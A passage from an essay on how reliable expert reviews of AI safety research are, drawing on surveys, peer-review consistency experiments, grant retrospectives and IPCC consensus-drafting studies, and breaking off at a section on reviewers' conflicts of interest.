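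| Eliciting Latent Knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 | 39 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 44 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 | 60 |
| Targeted changes to model behaviour, including unlearning | 3.00 (4) | 3.00 (5) | 9.00 | 67 |
| Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 | 76 |

Forecasting new abilities had the winning score of 21.25, which is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating. All three people who rated its importance gave it 5, and the four who rated its tractability gave it an average of 4.25.

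If one of the three had answered "neutral", average importance would have dropped to 4.33 and promise to 18.42, and the area would have come sixth. If one of the 16 people who rated the importance of detecting hidden abilities had answered two points lower, that area would have lost only about half a point of promise. The last place in the ranking also depends on just three people.

The general pattern is more reliable than the exact ranking. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while traditional machine learning theory is at the bottom. But different people rated different areas, so an area whose raters scored generously would rank higher. The survey was anonymous, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own subjects.

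The ranking also depends on the budget, which was $10 million over two years. Access control, which includes keeping intruders away from a model, has one of the highest importance scores but comes 44th because respondents doubted that this budget would achieve much. A government with $200 million to spend over ten years would need to ask about that budget instead, and might get a different order. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this and list such areas separately as long-term opportunities.

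The areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy have no scores because too few people rated them. A reader who sees only the ranking could easily mistake their absence for a low grade.

The physics graduate who chose unlearning from the catalogue might have hesitated after seeing its area rated near the bottom, though only four or five people rated that area and it includes other techniques. Eliciting Latent Knowledge was rated higher for importance than for tractability, which is closer to Thomas's opinion than to Soares's.

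### What alignment researchers said anonymously

A year earlier, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported the opinions of about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. All three work at AE Studio, the company whose catalogue entry contained the invented titles. Their survey is useful for studying softening because it was anonymous, so respondents had no need to worry about offending colleagues.

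Respondents generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. When Wentworth attacked the field later that year, many people in it apparently already shared some of his pessimism.

Berg and colleagues also asked respondents which research directions were promising, using categories from the 2023 Shallow Review. Interpretability and tests of models came first, and theoretical work came last. Respondents predicted this order well when asked what their colleagues thought. They were much worse at predicting their colleagues' opinions about timing. Most did not expect AI with human-level general abilities within five years but thought their colleagues did.

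Both surveys put testing near the top and theory near the bottom. This agreement could mean that experts can recognise good research, or that they follow the same fashion. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like testing and interpretability partly because these bring visible, prestigious results quickly. Wentworth makes a similar complaint about the "streetlight effect", where researchers work on problems because they are easy. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their company wants to pursue neglected approaches, so they have an interest in this explanation.

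The sample is a bigger problem because Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers. They offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took part, but nobody knows how many researchers saw the post and ignored it. Only about 40% of respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more. The results capture the mood among forum readers in early 2024 reasonably well, but they are weaker evidence of what the most experienced researchers believed.

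### Two committees for the same paper

Survey respondents may have different projects in mind when they score "interpretability", so some of their disagreement may not be about quality. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice run a cleaner test of agreement by sending the same papers to two separate committees.

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with more papers and did not tell the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results of the two experiments.

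| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |

The chance figures assume that each committee accepts papers at random, at the same rate as the real one, which was 22.7% in 2021. One random committee would accept a paper and the other reject it 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of the time. The real committees did clearly better, but a paper accepted by one had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other.

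If anything, the 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written and asked why the two decisions differed. The reviewers thought the paper was borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%.

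Ignorance of the work can't explain all of this disagreement. In a related survey, people who had written several papers together disagreed roughly a third of the time about which was better. They knew the papers as well as anyone could, so they presumably valued different things.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a score is personal. They split each one into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general generosity + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

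In their model, shared judgement contributes 1.28 to the variance in scores, reviewers' generosity 0.24, and individual opinion 1.27. Generosity matters least and is the easiest to correct, because a reviewer who gives everyone high marks is soon obvious. After they removed it, about half the remaining variation was shared judgement and half was individual opinion.

NeurIPS reviewers share a form and an idea of what an accepted paper looks like. People who grade whole research agendas share neither, and often disagree about how AI will develop, so their grades probably agree less.

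### Grant reviewers

Grant review is closer to what donors do, because the research has not happened yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process by having 43 reviewers judge 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the quality of any given application, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewers than on the proposal.

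This result is less damning than it sounds because Pier and colleagues asked reviewers to separate excellent proposals from good ones, with no bad ones included. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had eventually funded every one of these applications, some at once and the rest after revision.

One of the researchers told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers can find the same three faults in a proposal, and one can rate it excellent and the other mediocre.

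Reviewers for other funders have agreed more. Researchers often measure agreement with a coefficient that is near 0 when scores barely depend on the proposal and 1 when they depend only on it. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union research programme, reports high agreement and suggests that the proposals' high quality may partly explain it.

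Choosing reviewers more carefully may not help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They looked at factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, and most of the effects they found were small.

### Why bad work is easier to agree on

When the cut-off is strict, reviewers are bound to agree often about what to reject. In 2021, if one NeurIPS committee rejected a paper, the other rejected it too about 85% of the time, but a committee that rejected 77% of papers at random would have agreed 77% of the time. The same caution applies to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, in which pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the top ones.

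In 2021, the two committees disagreed on ordinary acceptance decisions 35% less than random committees would have. One committee also chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, with three in common. On those choices, they disagreed only 8% less than random committees would have. They were also considering which papers would interest a wide audience, which is largely a matter of taste.

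Cortes and Lawrence found something similar when they counted citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. This weak correlation suggests that reviewers could distinguish poor papers from passable ones better than good papers from great ones. Reviewers also made some large mistakes, such as rejecting a paper that has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

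Reviewers can be expected to agree more on which papers are flawed than on how to rank sound ones. A reviewer who finds a mistake in a proof can show it to a colleague, and one serious mistake is enough to reject a paper. To rank two sound papers, reviewers have to decide, without guidance, how much weight to give originality, rigour and usefulness. The best papers may also be so close in quality that small differences of opinion change their order. Reviewers do miss faults, though. In some of the 2021 disagreements, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had overlooked.

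This suggests that graders of safety research should spend more effort on failures, such as a lie detector that stops working on role-playing questions, and less on ranking the year's best papers. Larks did roughly the reverse by leaving out most weak work.

Hamilton's article describes a proposal for funders to act on the same idea by having reviewers reject the weaker applications and then choosing among the rest by lottery. This would save a panel from arguing over differences it probably can't detect. But a safety funder with a few dozen applications and a clear view of what the field lacks might reasonably prefer its own judgement.

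### Looking back at old grants

Reviewers can agree perfectly and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept whichever papers have the most references. Testing whether grades hold up therefore requires waiting to see what becomes of the work.

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) evaluates two rounds of grants from the fund to which Larks later gave his own money. The fund's managers explained in *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) that they had combined separate votes with joint discussion for the larger round. At least two years after the grants, Sempere searched the web and two forums for what each person had produced. He judged 23 grants worth $803,650 and left out five because he saw a conflict of interest.

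Six grants had gone better than expected, five had gone about as well as expected, three had fallen short of hopes, and three had failed. He found very little information about the other six.

The success rate depends on how one counts. Eleven of the 23 grants were successes, which is 48%, or 65% if the six unknown cases are left out. Weighted by grant size, the rate for all 23 is 41%, because the successful grants were smaller on average. Sempere gave a rate of 30 to 40%. He first took silence to mean failure, but after following up on some of the grants he learned that people had done work without publishing it or had put it somewhere hard to find.

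Sempere published only two of his verdicts in detail. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000, and his average views grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this better than expected, but noted that he couldn't measure the outcome that matters, which is whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000 and survived. He rated it as successful as expected, relying partly on the organiser's own account.

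These are two different ideas of success, and both depend on what Sempere originally expected. A low success rate may not be a bad sign. If a fund backs ten long shots and one changes the field, the donors will have done well even if the other nine fail.

Sempere also didn't compare the grantees with applicants the fund had turned down. If half of the rejected applicants did equally good work with other money, the managers' choices added little, even if their grantees did well. Cortes and Lawrence could make such a comparison only because they traced hundreds of rejected papers.

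LessWrong holds an annual review in which users vote on posts that are at least a year old. Voters have had time to notice whether they still use an idea, so their votes should depend less on first impressions than the upvotes a post gets in its first week. But a post can remain popular because its readers still hold the beliefs that made them like it. After a year, readers still disagreed about Wentworth's essay, and there was little new evidence about whether most researchers were working on the wrong problems.

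Success is especially hard to define in safety research because the field mainly aims to prevent things from happening. If nobody uses a model to build a weapon, a safeguard may have worked, or nobody capable may have tried. Citations and votes are easier to count, but they measure influence, which a mistaken paper can also have.

### Letter grades for companies

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year, a panel of independent experts grades nine AI companies on how responsibly they behave in six areas. The panel does not grade research, so a donor cannot use a company's F to judge whether a particular safety method works.

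In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore got the same letter grade despite a 0.27-point difference.

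The Future of Life Institute wants to pressure companies through their reputations, and letter grades suit that purpose because anyone can understand them. They are less useful for tracking small changes. For example, xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh, but no one can tell how much of that was due to the company rather than the graders unless a second panel grades the same evidence.

### One grade, an average and a spread

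Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores comes from the reviewers' own opinions. A single grade is still useful if the reader knows the grader's taste. Larks graded for six years, so a regular reader could learn that he was hard on buzzwords and adjust for it.

Averaging removes much of the personal part. With the same estimates, and after correcting for generosity, the shared part of an average score is

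1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27 / number of reviewers)

This gives 50% for one reviewer, 75% for three and 91% for ten. Most of the benefit comes from the first few reviewers, so a field review with three independent graders would be much better than one with a single grader. But the graders would have to grade the same work, which O'Brien and colleagues' respondents mostly did not. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that all the graders share, such as overrating a fashionable kind of research.

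An average can also describe an opinion that nobody holds. Seven people gave feature and circuit analysis, the study of the parts inside a model that carry concepts or computations, an average importance of 3.43, slightly above the neutral 3. O'Brien and colleagues also report a variance, a measure of how far the ratings spread around their average, of 2.95. Only two sets of seven ratings fit both numbers: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. In either case, most people thought the work important, two or three thought it was not, and nobody chose 3.

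A donor who saw only the average would probably have moved on to something with a higher score. If she had also seen the spread, she would have known to ask both sides for their reasons. She could also have seen that eight people rated the importance of testing whether interpretability methods work, with an average of 4.38 and a variance of only 0.55. The experts largely agreed that somebody should check the research, even though they disagreed about the research itself. The survey closed in the same month that Smith and colleagues published the disappointing results of their test of sparse autoencoders.

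O'Brien and colleagues report variances for 15 of the 76 areas, the five with the most agreement and the ten with the least. For the other 61, they report only the average.

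## What studies of climate assessments show about joint drafting

Most drafts of AI safety assessments are private, so the best evidence on joint drafting comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988, has completed six assessments for governments. Researchers have interviewed its authors and followed one of its summaries through every round of revision. Some of its reports are old enough for anyone to check their predictions against what happened.

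### Scientists first, then governments

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it. In each group, contributing authors supply text, data and graphs for the chapters, and lead authors combine this material and deal with reviewers' comments (Herrando-Pérez et al., 2019). According to UCAR, an American research consortium, the 2007 volume on physical science had 152 lead authors and received more than 30,000 written comments, or about 200 per lead author.

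The scientists also draft a short summary for policymakers, which governments must approve line by line. Delegates meet with some of the scientists to discuss and agree on every sentence, a process that Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) describe in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. Officials from 113 governments approved the 2007 physical science summary this way. Approval requires consensus, meaning that nobody in the room objects, so one delegation could hold up a sentence that all the others accepted.

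Scientists may therefore agree on a milder version of a claim before any delegate sees it, or delegates may cut it later. Most research on caution is about the scientists, and its main example is an estimate of sea-level rise.

### The sea-level range of 2007

The 2007 summary gave a range of 18 to 59 cm for sea level rise by 2100. It added up the expansion of seawater as it warms, the melting of mountain glaciers and the surface melting of ice sheets. It also assumed that ice would keep sliding off Greenland and Antarctica at the rate seen in recent years, and left out the possibility that it would speed up.

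The West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) describes how a large section of Larsen B, a nearby floating ice shelf, broke up in about five weeks in early 2002. The glaciers behind it then moved faster, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. Scientists' computer models of ice sheets could reproduce neither the collapse nor its effect on the glaciers.

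The IPCC's writers knew this at the time. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) lists four ways they could have handled it.

| Option | What the authors did |
|---|---|
| Use the ice-sheet models and warn readers about their faults | Decided against it and kept the unreliable part of the models out of the figures |
| Print several rough estimates made by simpler methods, and discuss how far to trust each | Considered it, but the research was new and had not yet passed peer review |
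| Present the range as a probable minimum | Considered it, but did not do it |
| Add up what they could calculate well, and assume that ice would keep flowing at its recent rate | Chose this |

They couldn't agree on a figure for faster ice loss because they disagreed about what the new observations meant. Some experts thought the changes might be a few years of noise in a system that normally changes over much longer periods. Others had begun to think the ice sheet was less stable than they had believed, and some thought the data too poor for any short-term estimate. The summary stated that there was "no consensus" on how large the effect would be.

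In 2001, the IPCC published a figure, though a very uncertain one, for how quickly West Antarctica could lose ice in the long run. Agreement later broke down. To find out why, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people involved and studied IPCC documents for *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). They concluded that new data were the main reason, and that new writing teams and a new division into chapters had made the disagreement worse.

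A note with the figures said that they excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and the text warned that the rise could be larger. But according to O'Reilly and colleagues, many readers remembered the numbers and not the warning. The range was also narrower than the one from 2001, and its upper end was lower. A planner who compared the two reports could reasonably have concluded that scientists had become more certain and less worried, when they had discovered that their models lacked something important. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres, more than three times the top of the official range.

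A review of AI safety research could have a similar problem. Its summary might give the lie detector's 94% accuracy in a table and mention below it that nobody has a reliable figure for role-playing questions. Both statements would be true, but most readers would remember only the 94%.

### Why a group might understate a danger

Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the push for consensus often led authors to set aside doubts about whether their models included the right processes. They drew on a handful of examples, including the sea-level range and estimates of warming that left out carbon from thawing permafrost. They added that once a summary contains a number, policymakers and scientists anchor on it and judge later evidence by how far it departs from that number. The article makes a plausible case but doesn't show how often this happens.

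Brysse and colleagues collected earlier comparisons of IPCC predictions with measurements, and two of them interviewed scientists who had worked on the ozone layer and on West Antarctica. The comparisons showed, for example, that the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006, while the IPCC's 2001 prediction was an average rise of less than 2 mm a year. Temperatures had risen within the predicted range, though towards the top of it. Brysse and colleagues concluded that recent assessments had either been about right or had predicted too little change.

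"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" argues that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, because they admire restraint and distrust emotion. Critics reinforce the habit. In February 1992, NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The science behind the warning was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

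*Discerning Experts* (2019), a book by Oppenheimer, Oreskes and others, uses interviews and historical documents to examine assessments of acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. The researchers found no fraud and little reason to distrust assessments in general, but they found that scientists tended to underestimate how severe a threat was and how soon it might arrive. The book's main findings also appear in *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, published by Scientific American.

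They explain this partly by what they call univocality, the feeling that experts must speak with one voice. Many scientists fear that officials will take disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Suppose most of a group thinks the answer to a question lies between 1 and 10, while a few members think it could be as high as 100. The group reports 1 to 10 because that is the range everyone accepts as possible.

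This can happen without anyone in the example being timid or dishonest. The procedure removes whatever the minority believes, so it understates a danger only when the minority is the more worried side. If most members feared something near 100 and a few thought the answer could be as low as 1, the same procedure would exaggerate the danger. The researchers add that assessments lean towards understatement because scientists expect to lose credibility if they overestimate a threat and to suffer little if they underestimate it. Some authors also prefer to give no estimate when the data conflict.

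These three studies should count for less than three independent studies. Oppenheimer worked on all of them, Oreskes on two, and all three use the West Antarctic ice sheet as an example. The failed predictions that Brysse and colleagues cite as evidence also overlap, because ice that melts faster than expected raises the sea faster than expected.

Some interviews come closer to direct evidence of softening. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, a contributing author to two IPCC assessments, thought that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. If Shanklin and Harris were right, some authors published milder conclusions than they believed. But these are two people's impressions of what their colleagues thought, and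 neither gave figures to compare with the text.

### What governments change

Governments can also remove material that the scientists wanted to keep. In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on limiting climate change. The scientists' draft included graphs of emissions by country income group. The approved summary omitted them, but the information stayed in the longer report, which governments do not edit line by line. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) covers the public argument among IPCC authors about the episode.

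The draft showed how emissions were shifting between richer and poorer countries, but officials who read only the approved version would have had to find this elsewhere. Still, the delegates who objected were not necessarily trying to hide facts. Rich countries have accepted heavier duties than poor ones in climate negotiations, so how a graph classifies a fast-growing economy can affect what other countries demand of it. Grouping the same data differently would have suggested a different conclusion about who should do more.

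Later, when governments approved the summary of the sixth assessment's final report, Finland proposed saying that fossil fuels were the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Finland seems to have proposed the line during the meeting, so it may not have been in the scientists' draft. The case shows that one government's objection can keep a plain statement out of a summary, but not that Saudi Arabia made the scientists remove one they had written.

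Mach and colleagues give a more favourable account of approval. They followed one summary from its early drafts to the final version and found that authors had made most of the revisions before the meeting with governments. These changes mainly improved clarity and scientific rigour. In the meeting, more of the changes concerned policy relevance, the choice of examples and the finer points of expert judgement.

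Chris Field, one of the researchers, told Inside Climate News, in *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, that the approval process is "a little jewel". He had a personal tie to the process, having co-chaired the IPCC working group on the effects of climate change. The study also cannot settle the argument about 2014, because a count of the kinds of change would look reassuring if delegates made a hundred helpful edits but deleted one important graph.

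The best argument for approval is that governments tend not to dispute the text afterwards. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025), in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, write that negotiators at United Nations climate talks don't usually question an approved summary. Their own governments have already accepted every sentence. By contrast, the United States could decline to sign the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. A negotiator may find a mild sentence that every country has accepted more useful than a stronger one that the most powerful country ignores.

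Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, accept that approval secures political support. But they warn that it is slow, brings political negotiation into a scientific text, and may affect what the summary emphasises or softens.

### Reasons to doubt the charge of caution

IPCC authors have defended the sea-level range. Several told interviewers that it was the best judgement possible with the information they had. India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) is a notice of a published letter that accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of "several misleading statements". The letter also disputed the idea that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk.

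The interviews provide some support for this defence. Nobody O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed about the case mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, reprinted that finding along with long passages from the paper. Curry, a climate scientist who is often critical of the IPCC, saw no misconduct by the IPCC authors. She thought they had been too confident in 2001 and had failed to explain in 2007 what had changed and why.

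Other groups of IPCC authors handled similar doubts differently in the same assessment. The working group on the effects of climate change gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level rise and stated how confident it was in that range. The scientists who assessed how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide reported the full range of estimates, which was wide. Joint drafting therefore doesn't force authors to leave out uncertain possibilities, though it may make leaving them out easier.

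The IPCC has also predicted too much. Its first assessment predicted faster warming and sea level rise than occurred. The 2007 assessment made slightly stronger claims about hurricanes than a group of ten experts who reviewed the evidence a few years later.

More recent disputes offer mixed evidence. When a newspaper article claimed that scientists had badly underestimated climate change, a researcher who reviewed it for Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, agreed that polar ice was melting faster than expected but said that many other changes were happening much as predicted. Scientists at Dartmouth College have since argued that one of the IPCC's severe sea-level projections is too high. Their detailed modeling of Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica found that its rapid collapse this century is highly unlikely, according to SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024). IPCC authors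 evidently publish dramatic possibilities, and other scientists sometimes think they go too far.

Even a wrong prediction doesn't show that joint drafting made it wrong. Nobody will know until 2100 how far the sea has risen by then, and if it has risen by a metre, the evidence available in 2007 may have been insufficient to predict it. To detect whether drafting softened a prediction, researchers would need a record of each author's private estimate from before the group began to negotiate.

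### What applies to AI safety reports

None of the three AI assessments requires governments to approve each sentence, so delegates could not change them the way they changed the 2014 summary. But scientists produced the sea-level range, and they had decided how to treat the missing ice before governments approved the summary. Bengio's writers or the members of the United Nations panel could make a similar choice.

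The panel is probably more exposed to it. Ressa said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, which is close to the rule that turns "possibly 100" into "1 to 10". Suppose most members think a safeguard stops nine attacks in ten, and several think it stops almost none. Everyone could sign the sentence "the safeguard does not stop every attack", but an official who read it would not learn that some members considered the safeguard nearly useless.

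The fear of seeming dramatic is harder to apply to AI safety reviews. Climate scientists worried that outsiders would call them alarmists if they overstated a danger. A safety researcher who says that sparse autoencoders performed badly in a test is unlikely to alarm the public, though she may annoy the people who work on them. The climate studies offer little evidence about holding back criticism to avoid annoying colleagues. AI panels also don't always avoid drama, as the United Nations panel's bleak verdict on AI agents shows.

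AI assessments can be updated and checked faster than climate assessments. The IPCC took more than three years to get from the outline of its 2007 physical science volume to the finished text. Some new estimates of ice loss missed the deadline, and readers then waited years for the next full assessment. Bengio and colleagues publish every year and added an update in between, so they can include late results much sooner. They can also find out sooner whether they were too mild about a method, because another laboratory can test a lie detector in a week, whereas a sea level projection can be checked only by waiting.

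### Ways to keep disagreement in the text

Oppenheimer, Oreskes and their colleagues recommend that assessment authors stop treating consensus as a requirement. If experts disagree, the text should explain how and why. There are several ways to do this, some of which the IPCC has already tried.

One way to draft jointly is to have authors agree on how strong the evidence is instead of on the conclusion. For the fifth assessment, the IPCC gave its authors a grid with the quality and amount of evidence on one axis and the level of agreement among experts on the other. Authors placed each main conclusion on the grid and had to defend the placement to colleagues. A sceptic who would never sign "ice loss will speed up" can still sign a statement that it may speed up, with low confidence. Governments had helped make room for such statements in 2007 by approving a sentence that described the response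 to climate change as a matter of managing risk, since a report about risk should include unlikely events with terrible consequences.

A low-confidence label doesn't show how opinion divides. Ten experts who are all slightly doubtful might choose the same label as a group in which five are convinced and five think the claim is nonsense. Printing the range of estimates would show the difference. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the 2007 authors could have published the possible figures for West Antarctica and stressed that they disagreed about them. Curry would also have included the full range of plausible scenarios, even back-of-the-envelope ones, with a rough likelihood for each where possible. But readers may give a careless guess the same weight as a careful calculation, so the authors would still have to explain which figures they trusted.

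Minority statements go further because they give reasons. United States Supreme Court judges who disagree with a ruling can publish their own opinion alongside it, and an assessment panel could let its members do the same. Members of the United Nations panel who believed a popular safety method didn't work could sign a paragraph explaining why, without the others having to endorse it. Readers would get some of what they now get from a critic like Soares, including a name and an argument that the method's supporters could answer.

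Letting dissenters publish separate statements would make it easier for officials to pick the opinion that suited them. An AI company could likewise quote two optimistic dissenters and ignore 38 worried colleagues. A panel could limit the problem by printing the number of people on each side and requiring dissenters to cite evidence. It would still have to decide how many members must agree on a separate statement, since allowing one from any single member could make the report very long.

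Having separate teams review the same evidence would show how much a conclusion depends on who wrote it. Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed that more short reports on particular risks be written by small groups, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts", with full assessments no more than once a decade. Two teams could review the evidence on pre-release safety testing without seeing each other's drafts, much as two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. If both wrote that the tests were unreliable, officials could be more confident that the judgement did not come from one chair or one awkward compromise. The teams would need different members, which is difficult in such a small field.

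The easiest remedy may be to ask authors for their views before they start writing. Each could privately answer a dozen questions, such as how likely a given safeguard is to survive a month of determined attacks. The secretariat could then print the spread of answers, without names, beside the agreed text. Readers would see if the median author gave the safeguard a 10% chance while the group described it as "promising but in need of further work". The answers would also give researchers a record of individual authors' views, which they lack for the 2007 sea-level range.

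## Conflicts of interest among reviewers

If authors recorded private estimates before drafting, readers could see how much the group had moderated its members' views, but not where those views came from. An author who gives a safeguard a 10% chance of surviving a month of attacks may have tested it carefully, but she may also own shares in a company that sells a competing safeguard.

### Why so many reviewers have ties

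People who understand a safety method well enough to judge it have usually worked on it or on a rival method. A few funders pay for much of the field, so reviewers often depend on the same grantmaker as the people they review. They may also apply to those people for jobs later. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, stated in its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* that many of its staff were active in organisations and communities that benefited from its grants, or had close personal ties to them.

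Several reviews also share contributors. At least five people who planned the first *Singapore Consensus* (2025) or coordinated its writing contributed to the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*: Bengio, Stuart Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper. Within about a year, Casper worked on both of these expert assessments and helped with a catalogue, the 2025 Shallow Review.

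*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* describes a medical scheme for conflicts of interest that covers intellectual and personal interests as well as financial and professional ones. A reviewer has a financial conflict if her income comes from a grant from the funder whose choices she is assessing, and a professional one if she hopes the laboratory under review will hire her. Friendships and romances create personal conflicts. She has an intellectual conflict if she has argued for an answer for years and would find it hard to admit it was wrong.

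Intellectual conflicts are hard to tell apart from expertise, because anyone who has thought about a problem for ten years will have opinions about it. Soares gave his best verdicts to work that MIRI, his own institute, supported. MIRI presumably offered the money because Soares and his colleagues already thought the work was good, so what looks like a financial conflict may be an intellectual one. If a rule had barred him from discussing anyone MIRI funded, readers would have seen his criticism and almost none of his praise.

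### Ties behind each kind of review

Larks started with few conflicts of interest and strict views about them, and he had criticised others for being lax. By his last review, in 2021, he had many conflicts, and another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing them all individually. He therefore told readers to assume he could have a conflict with any organisation in the review.

Larks's general warning about conflicts of interest was honest, but readers could do little with it. Suppose a grader has ties to three of the twenty organisations he covers. If he names the three, a donor can ignore those verdicts and use the other seventeen. If he gives a warning that covers all twenty, she has to discount every verdict a little or carry on as before. There is no evidence that Larks favoured anyone, but the warning matters most for his one-line verdicts, which readers have to take on trust.

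The 2025 Shallow Review has ties to some of the researchers it covers as well as to its funder, Coefficient Giving. Arb Research thanks more than 30 people for feedback and other help, and some of them work on agendas in the catalogue. They include Nanda, Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of what it means for an AI system to share a person's goals.

Asking researchers to check the entries on their own work is a sensible way for non-specialists to avoid mistakes. But a researcher will probably correct a wrong title sooner than suggest a stronger critique of her work, although FOCAL did volunteer a criticism of itself in 2023. Because the catalogue has no scores, its writers have fewer ways to favour a friend or a funder. They could still do so through their choice of what to include and how hopefully they describe it, but no source shows that they have.

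Bengio and colleagues name an affiliation for nearly every contributor. The writers include people from Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), SaferAI (which rates how AI companies manage risk), Epoch AI (which tracks AI progress) and GovAI. Bengio is affiliated with LawZero, a non-profit he founded to design safer AI systems. These groups have a professional interest in some of the report's subjects. For example, Apollo might get more work if governments believe reliable testing is hard and needs investment. That doesn't make what the report says about testing false, and nothing shows that Apollo's writer influenced it.

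Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have much more money at stake than the 34 writers but had less control over the draft, because their representatives only commented on it. None of the writers lists any of these companies as an affiliation. The review by civil society groups was not fully separate from the writing, because five of the roughly 30 groups, including SaferAI and GovAI, also had someone on the writing team.

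The contributor list doesn't mention grants, shares or consulting work, and it describes two writers only as "independent", without naming former employers or current clients. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, which covered the first edition, the Chair chose the writers and had the final say on scope and wording. The gov.uk page for *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) confirms that the team followed these procedures. As Chair, Bengio, who has interests of his own, was therefore largely responsible for managing the writers' conflicts.

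### Do conflicts change what reviewers recommend?

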